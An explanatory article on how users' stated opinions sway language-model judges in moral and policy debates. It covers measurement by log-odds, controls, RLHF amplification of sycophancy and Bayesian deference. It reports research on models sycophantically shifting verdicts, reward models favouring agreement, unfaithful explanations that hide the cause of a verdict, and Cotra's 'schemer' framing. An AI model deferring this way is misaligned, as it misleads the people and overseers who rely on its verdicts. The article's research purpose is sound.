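# How stated opinions sway language-model judges of moral and policy arguments

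## What a model judge does and how a shift in its verdict is measured

A model judge is a language model that chooses between arguments or answers, or scores them, in place of a human reader. Suppose a user gives the judge the motion that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, with first an argument for it and then one against. The judge picks the second argument and puts the probability that this side has the better case at 0.60. The user then submits the same text with one added line, "I think the second side is wrong." The probability drops to 0.45, and the judge now picks the first side.

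The extra line is a cue, meaning a statement of someone's opinion or certainty that adds no argument to the case. The same case without the cue is the blind condition, and the difference between the two verdicts is the verdict shift. A shift does not establish sycophancy, which means moving toward a person's stated view because it is theirs and not because of its merits. The judge may have treated the user's opinion as weak evidence, or its verdict may have differed by chance on a second run.

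### Judges, cues and training

A model judge can score each item alone, compare two, or rank a whole list, and it often explains its verdict. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that results in one format do not reliably match results in another. An answer that scores 5 alone can lose a direct comparison to one that scored 4, and a judge can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. So a shift in scores does not necessarily mean a shift in choices between two sides.

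Developers use model judges to grade benchmark answers that are too open-ended for an answer key, and to classify content in live products. They also use judges as reward signals, where the judge scores a second model's outputs and training pushes that model toward outputs that score well. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, point out that the second model can then learn to exploit the judge's biases without getting any better at the task. For example, a judge that favours agreement with the user would train the second model to agree with users.

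Judges also decide debates. In this oversight method, first proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge weaker than either of them. The hope is that a judge who could not settle the question alone can still tell which case holds up against rebuttal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, each debater receives one of two opposing statements and must defend it for three rounds without conceding. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues one side, possibly the wrong one, without an opponent. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two set-ups measures what the opponent contributes.

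*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) prompts its judge to choose the right stance "based on the arguments provided". A judge that followed this instruction literally would give no weight to a bare statement such as "I think the second side is wrong", because it is not one of those arguments.

Three kinds of cue matter below: the user's own view, as in the road-charging case; the authority cue, which attributes a view to experts ("most transport economists reject this motion"); and a debater's certainty. Zhou and colleagues illustrate certainty with a wrong answer that opens with "Undoubtedly" and asserts that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Certainty is the hardest to isolate because it is part of the argument's wording. An experimenter can simply delete a user's opinion, but has to rewrite a debater's speech to change its tone, which can easily change the content too.

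Keeping arguments out of the cue takes care, even in simple cases. "I think the second side is wrong, because its traffic figures are from 2009" contains a reason, and a good judge should shift its verdict if the reason is good. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tried to avoid this in *Pander Score*, a benchmark of how far models' expressed beliefs follow their users'. They chose claims on which a user was unlikely to know anything the model did not, generated prompts meant to avoid new evidence, and had two other models screen out any prompts that contained it.

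The judge's training is also relevant. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example responses. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce responses that people prefer, or that a model of their choices scores highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict people's preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

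### Shifts, flips and log-odds

The simplest measure of a cue's effect is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes sides. It is also easy to misread. To see why, it helps to put the verdict on a different scale. If a judge gives one side probability p, the log-odds of that side are

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and the shift is the log-odds with the cue minus the log-odds in the blind condition. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.50, positive above it and negative below, so a verdict flips when the log-odds change sign.

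In the road-charging case the blind verdict of 0.60 has log-odds of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The verdict of 0.45 has log-odds of about −0.20. The shift is therefore about −0.61, enough to cross zero. Now apply the same shift to judges that started out surer of the second side:

| Blind probability | Blind log-odds | Log-odds with cue | Probability with cue | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.45 | yes |
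| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.59 | 0.83 | no |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.99 | 0.98 | no |

The cue was equally strong in every row, but a flip rate counts its effect in only one of the three. Raw probability is not a much better measure, because it drops by fifteen points in the first row, seven in the second, and less than one in the third.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a reason to trust log-odds over the other two. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the odds were beforehand, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Botas and colleagues choose log-odds for this reason, noting that a move from 0.50 to 0.55 is close to trivial, whereas the numerically smaller move from 0.95 to 0.99 is large. In log-odds, the first is about 0.20 and the second about 1.65.

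Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, split the problem into two quantities. The gap is the model's initial preference, in log-odds, for its own answer over the one named in the cue. The push is how much the cue reduces that preference. The model flips to the named answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. In the example, the gap is 0.41 and the push is 0.61. A judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 has a gap of 2.20, so the push would have to be more than three and a half times as large to flip its verdict.

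Yao and colleagues ran 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and sorted the questions by how firmly each model held its answer. Within a given model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three from the least firmly held fifth of answers to the most firmly held, while the gap grew several-fold and the flip rate fell steeply. They conclude that a model's overall flip rate mostly reflects the size of its gaps.

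Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, find the same dependence in commercial models judging short moral vignettes. Pooled over ten models, a user's contrary opinion raised the flip rate by about 40 percentage points more on vignettes near the boundary between a model's verdicts than on those where the model had given the same answer every time. Two research groups could therefore report very different flip rates for the same judge because one picked harder cases. A low flip rate also does not prove good judgment, because a judge that rarely changes its verdicts keeps the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

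Flips still matter when a debate has to produce a winner, since a drop from 0.90 to 0.83 in the judge's probability doesn't change who wins. The same drop lowers the reward by 0.07 if the probability itself is used as the reward signal. A flip rate counts only changes of winner, so it is a mistake to read it as the strength of a cue.

Researchers can also get the probability in different ways. Yao and colleagues read it from the model's internal scores for each answer letter, which is exact, but many commercial providers do not expose these scores. A second method is to run the same case many times and count how often the model gives each verdict. A third is to ask the model how confident it is. The judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) marks each debater correct or incorrect and gives a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00, so "incorrect" at 0.70 means a 0.30 chance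 that the debater is right. These methods can give different results, and models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it.

### Chance, and the mere mention of an answer

Some verdicts will change when a model judges the same case twice, even with no cue, because many systems pick their words partly at random and verdicts near 0.50 can fall on either side. Anyone who uses the raw flip rate to measure the cue's effect will count these changes as part of it.

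*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue of judge biases, compared each judge's first verdict with its verdict on an unchanged repeat and with its verdict after a cue. GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict in 85.6% of cases on the unchanged repeat and in 84.6% when one answer carried an invented citation, so the citation accounts for almost none of the changes. Without the repeat, the citation would have seemed to sway the judge about one time in seven. When the cue was a claim that most people preferred one of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict in only 63.8% of cases, far below its rate on the unchanged repeat.

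The rate at which verdicts change without any pressure differs from judge to judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a stress test of nine models by researchers at Meta, found a rate of 2 to 9%, but it can be much higher on hard material. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models Huang and Zhang tested, changed about a quarter of its answers to long arithmetic problems without pressure. Huang and Zhang therefore pair every test with a control that deletes the user's line and keeps every other character, then subtract the control's flip rate. Random changes have less effect on a signed shift averaged over many cases, because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

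Deleting the line may not be a sufficient control, because a sentence that says "the answer is B" also mentions B. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of the mention alone by inserting "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B. On their main dataset, this sentence shifted answers between half as much and as much as attributing the answer to a professor did. Part of what looks like deference may therefore be an effect of naming an answer. In the road-charging case, the analogous control would be a line that mentions the second side without judging it.

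Researchers apparently still need controls even when a judge explains its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of answers, swapped the labels, and recorded the verdicts and stated reasons. When the labels dated one piece of creative writing to 2025 and the other to 1950, swapping them changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first piece by 71 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates.

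### Opinions before the verdict, objections after it

In the opening example, the user's opinion is in the prompt before the judge gives its verdict. Many sycophancy experiments instead let the model answer, then object ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") and count how often it changes its answer. It would be a mistake to pool results from the two designs.

Yao and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the question, fine-tuned models switched to X in 12 to 52% of cases, depending on the model. When it came as a reply to the model's answer, they switched in 61 to 100% of cases. With the sentence before the question, the switch rate fell to a few percent on the fifth of questions that models answered most firmly. With the sentence after the answer,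 firmness no longer protected against switching in most of these models, and several switched on nearly all of their firmest answers.

One plausible reading is that a cue in the prompt is another input to a decision the model has not yet made, while an objection comes after the model has answered and invites a retraction. In a related finding, Kim and Khashabi (2025) report in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorse a counterargument more readily when a user raises it as a follow-up than when they have to evaluate both positions side by side.

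Huang and Zhang separated replies that assert the opposite verdict from replies that only dispute the one given. Models that shifted most under one wording of an opposing opinion tended to shift most under the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The same was true across wordings of a dispute, with a correlation of 0.88. Between an opinion and a dispute the average correlation was −0.01, so knowing which models shift most when a user states a contrary view gives essentially no indication of which shift most when a user only expresses doubt.

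*Jagged Judges* applies pressure only after the first verdict, and it acknowledges that most judges today run once and probably never receive an objection. Its results therefore apply most directly to judges that handle appeals, such as a content moderator whose decisions users can contest. For a judge that reads a finished debate and rules once, the relevant test is whether a cue in the prompt shifts the verdict.

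### When no answer is provably right

When a model changes its answer to an arithmetic problem, a researcher can tell whether the change is a correction or a mistake. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) starts with a "follow rate", the share of responses that end up matching what the user asserted, and separates cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. This distinguishes a judge that follows only correct users from one that follows everyone, which the follow rate alone may not do.

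Datasets of moral and political questions often come with benchmark labels, the answers that the dataset counts as correct. On a question such as whether a city should charge drivers, the label records a convention or a majority view rather than an established fact. Huang and Zhang do not treat the consensus labels on their moral vignettes as truth and measure only changes in the verdict. The Meta researchers likewise leave out their political items when they count how many flips went toward the right answer.

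We can still test whether a judge's verdict depends on the user's opinion without knowing whether road charging is a good idea. The judge is given the road-charging case twice with identical arguments, once with the user saying "I think the second side is wrong" and once with "I think the first side is wrong". If it sides with the user both times, its verdict depended on the user's stated opinion.

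The test does not show which verdict was better, or whether the blind verdict was good. Zhou and colleagues separate judgment bias, where irrelevant features of the case systematically move the verdict, from judgment error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality. They criticise measures of pure stability for conflating the two, and they count bias only on cases that the judge originally got right. This requires labels for the correct verdicts, because without them a judge that always picks the first side, whatever the arguments, appears perfectly robust.

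Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer two partial workarounds for the problem and apply them to moral judgments among other tasks. In the first, they ask the model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from a named third person, then with the same opinion from the user, and measure the shift in log-odds at each step. If an opinion deserves some weight as information, the shift for the third person should roughly reflect that weight, and any further shift when the opinion is the user's is suspect.

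The second measure checks whether the model's answer is consistent with its own probability estimates. Suppose a judge puts the probability that an act was wrong at 0.50. It also says that a certain fact about the case would be 80% likely if the act was wrong and 40% likely if it was not. By Bayes' rule, learning that fact should raise the judge's probability to about 0.67. If it answers 0.85 after the user has also expressed an opinion, its error is 0.18, which can be calculated without knowing whether the act was wrong. However, a judge can be consistent and still inaccurate if its initial estimates are bad. Atwell and colleagues also find that some models adjust too little to new evidence. For those models, a user's opinion that pushes in the same direction as the evidence can bring the answer closer to the one Bayes' rule gives, so sycophancy lowers the measured error.

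## The case that training rewards judges for agreeing

Language-model judges may shift their verdicts toward a user's opinion because training rewarded agreement. On this account, people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so the reward model in RLHF, also called a preference model, learns to favour agreement, and the language model trained on its scores agrees more. When developers later use that language model as a judge, it still tends to favour the opinion stated in the prompt.

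### Approval as a training target

The idea that training rewards agreement is older than most of the measurements. In *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) compares people training a powerful model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by their behavior in tests the child makes up. Three kinds of applicants can pass these tests: "Saints", who really want to help; "Sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and "Schemers", who play along until they can pursue plans of their own.

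Human evaluators are in the child's position because they reward what looks good to them. Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers make a lot of money. It may learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, where the returns look excellent until the schemes collapse. Punishing such behaviour might produce an honest model, or one that hides the behaviour better.

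Cotra was writing about future systems, and seeking approval covers much more than agreeing. Perez and colleagues (2022) tested agreement specifically. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) recounts that users in the experiment introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for instance on politics or philosophy, and RLHF-trained models gave matching answers to multiple-choice questions. Like Cotra, Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human preferences caused this. If so, data from people comparing replies should show an advantage for agreement.

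### What raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues looked for that advantage in hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature φ counts as +1 if the first reply has more of it, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are level. A logistic regression then predicts the crowdworker's choice:

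P(first reply preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability, so each weight α is the amount that one feature adds to the log-odds of being chosen. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that each weight was probably small and equally likely to be positive or negative.

Using 23 features, the regression predicted the human choice in 71.3% of pairs left out of its training data, almost matching a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (about 72%). All else equal, a reply was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This feature was consistently among the most predictive when the researchers left out parts of the data or removed other features from the regression, though an authoritative tone predicted the choice better in some of these checks. Raters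 also favoured truthful replies.

No single feature changed the probability that a reply would be preferred by more than about 6 points. Even a 6-point advantage is a modest preference, since a reply that has it wins 56 of 100 comparisons against an otherwise equal reply, which corresponds to a log-odds weight of about 0.24.

A newer study suggests that some of the preference for agreement in training data is harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In hh-rlhf, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 35.5% of cases and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices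 from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

On contested claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap in favor of the more validating reply was 14.7 points in hh-rlhf and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena, but only 3.3 in Community Alignment. For such claims that the grader classed as invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less validating reply. Only some groups of raters, under some instructions, therefore reward agreement, and moral questions seem to be among those where they do so most.

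### Optimising against the preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested how the preference model affects the language model's behaviour. One method is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the reply. The researchers used the preference model behind Claude 2 and measured three kinds of sycophancy: warmer feedback on a text the user claims to like (feedback sycophancy), a change in accuracy when the user hints at an answer (answer sycophancy), and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem (mimicry).

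Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as N rose to 32, but feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose over the course of Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning. In a second model, trained against a different preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Both models were sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

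Defenders of the training explanation can reply that a preference model that firmly penalised sycophancy would have trained it away, and this one did not. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the preference model scores. With that request, best-of-N sampling consistently selected less sycophantic replies.

They then tested the preference model on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user as fact. The model rated a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects how polished the replies were, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the brief corrections were written by hand. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it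 still favored the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The habit could also come from model judges, which developers use as well as human raters to supply rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained under instructions that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and grew to almost 3 points after a thousand. The researchers picked these 20 values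 because they were likely to produce the effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions.

### How a small preference grows

Why would optimisation raise sycophancy in one case and lower it in another? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions mathematically. Their argument starts from the standard description of RLHF, in which training looks for a policy π, meaning a probability for every possible reply y to a prompt x, that maximises

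average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A high β makes it cheap to move far from the base model in pursuit of reward. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

The reward-tilted policy multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

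Now suppose that the user has stated a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that endorse it and those that correct it. Let p be the base model's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies, weighted by how likely the base model is to give them, and m₀ the same average over correcting replies. After training, the probability of agreeing is

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

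which is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Put in log-odds, training adds ln(m₁/m₀) to the model's inclination to agree. Under light pressure, the sign of that shift depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Under heavy pressure the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring replies, so a handful of excellent corrections can reverse the direction. Mixed results like those for Claude 2 are compatible with this account.

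The reward is learned from people's comparisons of replies. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. Shapira and colleagues pair every agreeing reply with every correcting one, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, and average them. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data to learn them, agreeing replies earn a higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

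Even if agreeing replies win most comparisons, training won't necessarily increase agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so light optimisation would make the model agree less.

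In an example that goes the other way, a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. For simplicity, assume the model can only agree with the user or correct them. The base model agrees 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply. The reward gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Optimisation pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of agreeing |
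|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 94% |

With β at 10, the model agrees 94% of the time, although only 60% of raters wanted it to. If 60% had preferred the correction instead, agreement would have fallen to 3% with β at 5. Strong optimisation makes the model nearly always do what a modest majority of raters prefer, so a 6-point preference in the data could matter.

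Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that removes only the increase. Among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model, they choose the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training will produce it if the reward for agreeing replies is first reduced by

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

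In the muscle example λ is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap and returns the probability of agreeing to 20%. The probability does not fall further because the method does not remove sycophancy the base model already had. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts on which the user is wrong. They did not train a model with either version.

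Someone has to decide in which prompts the user is wrong. This is easy for the question about muscle and fat, but people don't agree on which users are wrong about road charging. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from siding with users who have the better case. The amplification result avoids this limitation because it holds for any behaviour that can be scored, including agreement on a contested question.

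### How often the conditions hold

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling made agreement more frequent as N grew. On the rest, where correcting replies scored higher, it made agreement less frequent. Both results match the theory's predictions. However, they used different instructions to generate the two sets of replies, so some of the gap in scores may come from reward models scoring an encouraging style higher.

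*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder problem for the first step of the argument. It studied OLMo 3, an open model that abandoned correct answers when challenged 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. If the training data had rewarded agreement, the preferred replies should have agreed with users more often than the rejected ones, but 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected replies did so. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

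The outcome depended on which models had written the replies. In about half of the data, a large Qwen model that often gives way to users wrote all the preferred replies, and a small one that rarely does wrote all the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs alone gave way 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Preference training was clearly responsible, but this didn't require raters to prefer agreement. The test measured whether the model gave way to objections after it had answered, which the evidence on opinions and disputes suggests is a different behaviour from following an opinion in the prompt.

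### From assistants to judges

If the habit of agreeing carries over to judging, a judge should side with the user whichever position the user holds. Shapira and colleagues note that raters can favour agreement on both sides of the same issue, so a dataset with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of road charging would not remove the habit. The judge's verdict should also shift more in response to the user's own opinion than to the same opinion from a stranger, and more after preference training than before it.

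Judges flip their verdicts mostly in close cases, but this pattern is less useful for telling the explanations apart. It fits a trained habit of agreeing with the user that is about equally strong in every case, and it also fits a judge that treats the user's opinion as evidence.

The argument is weakest where it moves from answering users to judging debates. The preference data record which replies people liked when an assistant was talking to a user, where agreeing means telling the user that they are right. A debate judge is instead instructed to decide which of two other parties argued better. The theorem applies to such a verdict only if the learned reward favours verdicts that match the user's view, and neither Sharma and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues measured whether it does. This can't be assumed, because the reward favoured correction on most of the factual prompts.

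The closest evidence is that assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, but those assistants were assessing one text for the person who had praised it, with no opposing side to consider. The preference model in the misconception test did choose between two texts, as a judge does, but both were replies to the user, and one told the user what they already believed. A judge may have much less reason to please anyone when two debaters are addressing each other's arguments.

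## The case that a stated opinion is evidence

A judge might also shift toward an opinion because the opinion is evidence about the arguments. The user in the road-charging case says only "I think the second side is wrong", but they may think so because they noticed a flaw in the second argument that the judge missed. Botas and colleagues, whose benchmark measures sycophancy, accept that such cases exist. A patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis, for example, is not being sycophantic. A judge that ignored everyone else's opinions would fail to correct mistakes that a second reader could have caught.

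### How far a judge should move

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable shift. Suppose the judge gives the second side a probability of 0.60 of having the better case, and a source then says that the second side is wrong. Suppose too that the source is right 70% of the time, whichever side is better, and that its mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the second side really is better, the source will say otherwise only by mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If the first side is better, the source will say so 70% of the time. The judge's new probability for the second side should be

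(0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

The verdict flips, and it should. In log-odds, a source of reliability q moves the judge toward the source's view by

ln( q / (1 − q) )

which is 0.85 for a reliability of 0.70. A source that does no better than a coin toss has a q of 0.50, so the shift is ln(1) = 0 and the judge should stay at 0.60. A source that is usually wrong should push the judge the other way.

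| Reliability of the contrary source | Shift in log-odds | Judge that started at 0.60 | Judge that started at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | −0.41 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | −0.85 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | −2.20 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

A source that disagrees with the judge should reverse the verdict only if the source's reliability exceeds the judge's confidence in that verdict, so the right amount of deference depends on both the judge and the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same dependence in nine models. When a source's mistakes were near misses, equally reliable advice helped a model on questions where it was weak and harmed it where it was strong. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the nine.

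The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how reliable a source must be to justify a given shift. The judge in the opening example fell from 0.60 to 0.45 when the user disagreed, which is the correct response to a source that is right about 65% of the time. Anyone who calls the shift excessive is therefore claiming that the user is right less often than that, or that the user's opinion is not independent.

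A user's opinion is often not independent of the judge's. The user may have formed it by asking a chatbot about the same two arguments, in which case it could repeat mistakes the judge is likely to make itself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes a human version of this problem. A user tells a chatbot their hypothesis, the chatbot replies with examples that fit it, and the user counts these as independent evidence. The user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

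The source must also be reliable about the answer itself. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model must infer which of two urns is in use from a simulated reporter, who draws a chip and tells the truth about its colour 80% of the time. If the urns hold similar mixes of colours, even a truthful report is weak evidence about which urn it is, so a report can shift the log-odds by at most ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability that the reporter tells the truth. Likewise, an honest user's opinion on road charging is weak evidence if the user knows little about the subject.

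### The debater who has to say it

In most debate experiments the researcher assigns each debater a side. A debater assigned the second side will assert that it is right whether or not it is. The assertion has probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The bare assertion therefore provides no evidence, however capable the debater is, and a judge at 0.60 before hearing it should stay at 0.60.

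The arguments of a debater assigned to a side can still be evidence. If debaters find an argument this good 60% of the time when defending the better side and 40% of the time when defending the worse side, it should raise the judge's log-odds for the side it supports by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. A debater's tone can also be evidence, but only if it uses more confident language when it is right. If it would write "undoubtedly" for either side, the word should not affect the judge. A debater's assertion provides some evidence when debaters may choose their side or concede, because what they say then depends on the information they have.

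People seem to make this kind of allowance. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research on epistemic vigilance, the psychologists' term for keeping track of other people's reliability and motives. In one example, people found scientific research less credible after learning that a private company or donor had paid for it.

### What "reliable" means on a question of value

Being right 70% of the time has a much clearer meaning for the latitudes of cities than for questions like whether a city should charge drivers. Moral realists hold that such questions have correct answers, so on their view a person can be right about them 70% of the time, as a doctor can be about diagnoses. But nobody can check that person's record. A judge could count how often the source agreed with it on easy cases, but this partly measures whether the two think alike, and people who agree that cruelty is wrong still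 disagree about road charging.

Another answer is to replace correctness with something people can observe, such as a majority vote, a benchmark label, or the conclusion of a citizens' panel that has heard both sides for several days. A source that matched the panel in 70 of 100 past cases can then be given a reliability of 0.70. But the judge is then estimating the probability that the panel would agree, and someone who thinks the panel has bad values has no reason to care about that estimate.

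A judge can also separate the factual parts of a question from the moral ones. Whether charging drivers reduces traffic and who ends up paying are factual matters, and a transport economist may be very reliable on both. Economics doesn't settle how to weigh cleaner air against the cost to a night-shift worker who has to drive. The judge could let the economist's opinion change its view of the traffic, and change its verdict only as far as the verdict depends on traffic. Most of what expert opinion can contribute to a policy debate is probably of this factual kind.

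On anti-realist views, there are no moral facts to be reliable about, and an opinion expresses what a person values. The opinion is then much better evidence about the user than about the motion, which matters when the user wants advice on their own decision. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advising or Convincing?* that what matters for questions with no correct answer is "whose judgment the user is receiving". A model that overrides the user's position takes the decision away from them, and a model that adopts it leaves them more confident without having tested it. On public policy, three of the six models in the study mostly followed the user's leaning, one pushed its own view, and two usually gave no verdict, so developers have evidently not settled on one approach. The case for deferring to users on their own decisions doesn't extend to a debate judge, who isn't advising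 the user.

### Distance, ownership and allies

A judge that is given the reliability of an opinion can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should update. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied how models respond to other views on moral questions. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas, including trolley problems, the allocation of scarce resources, and whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). The researchers compared the probabilities of these answers before and after presenting each new view.

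The first study varied how far a new view was from the model's own. Each model saw a reminder of its earlier answer and an argument for a position on the opposite side of the scale. When that position was at most two steps away, models closed 30 to 50% of the gap. When it was four or more steps away, they closed 7 to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the exact position in 157 trials at the longer distances. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and yielded more to distant positions than to near ones. Weaker arguments for distant positions do not seem to explain the pattern, since adjusting for argument quality and length changed the effect of distance by only 3 to 19%. But the difference looks smaller in steps than in percentages. A model that closes 40% of a two-step gap moves 0.8 steps, and so does one that closes 20% of a four-step gap.

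The second study removed the argument, so it is the closest of the three to a bare opinion in a judge's prompt. Wang and Koch picked a position that the model had not favoured and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred this position to its real first choice in 91% of cases when the prompt called it the model's own answer, 44% when it was the user's, and 17% when it was another AI's. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. Five other models, most of them newer, were much less sensitive to the label, with a difference of 5 to 27 percentage points between the "own answer" and "another AI" rates. By varying the wording, they traced the effect to the word "your". Models that had adopted the planted position often kept it even after seeing an argument for their real first choice. Seven models did so in 26 to 47% of cases,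 and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%.

The third study placed seven of the models in discussions with three copies of themselves, which argued for positions the researchers had chosen. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 lost confidence in their first answer fairly steadily as more copies opposed it. The other five stayed above their starting confidence as long as at least one copy supported them. GPT-4o, Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4-mini gained more confidence when one copy agreed and two disagreed than when all three agreed. GPT-4o's probability for its first answer, for example, rose by 0.27 with one copy in agreement and by 0.13 with three. When all three copies disagreed, GPT-5.4's probability fell by 0.38, while DeepSeek-V3.2's still rose by 0.22.

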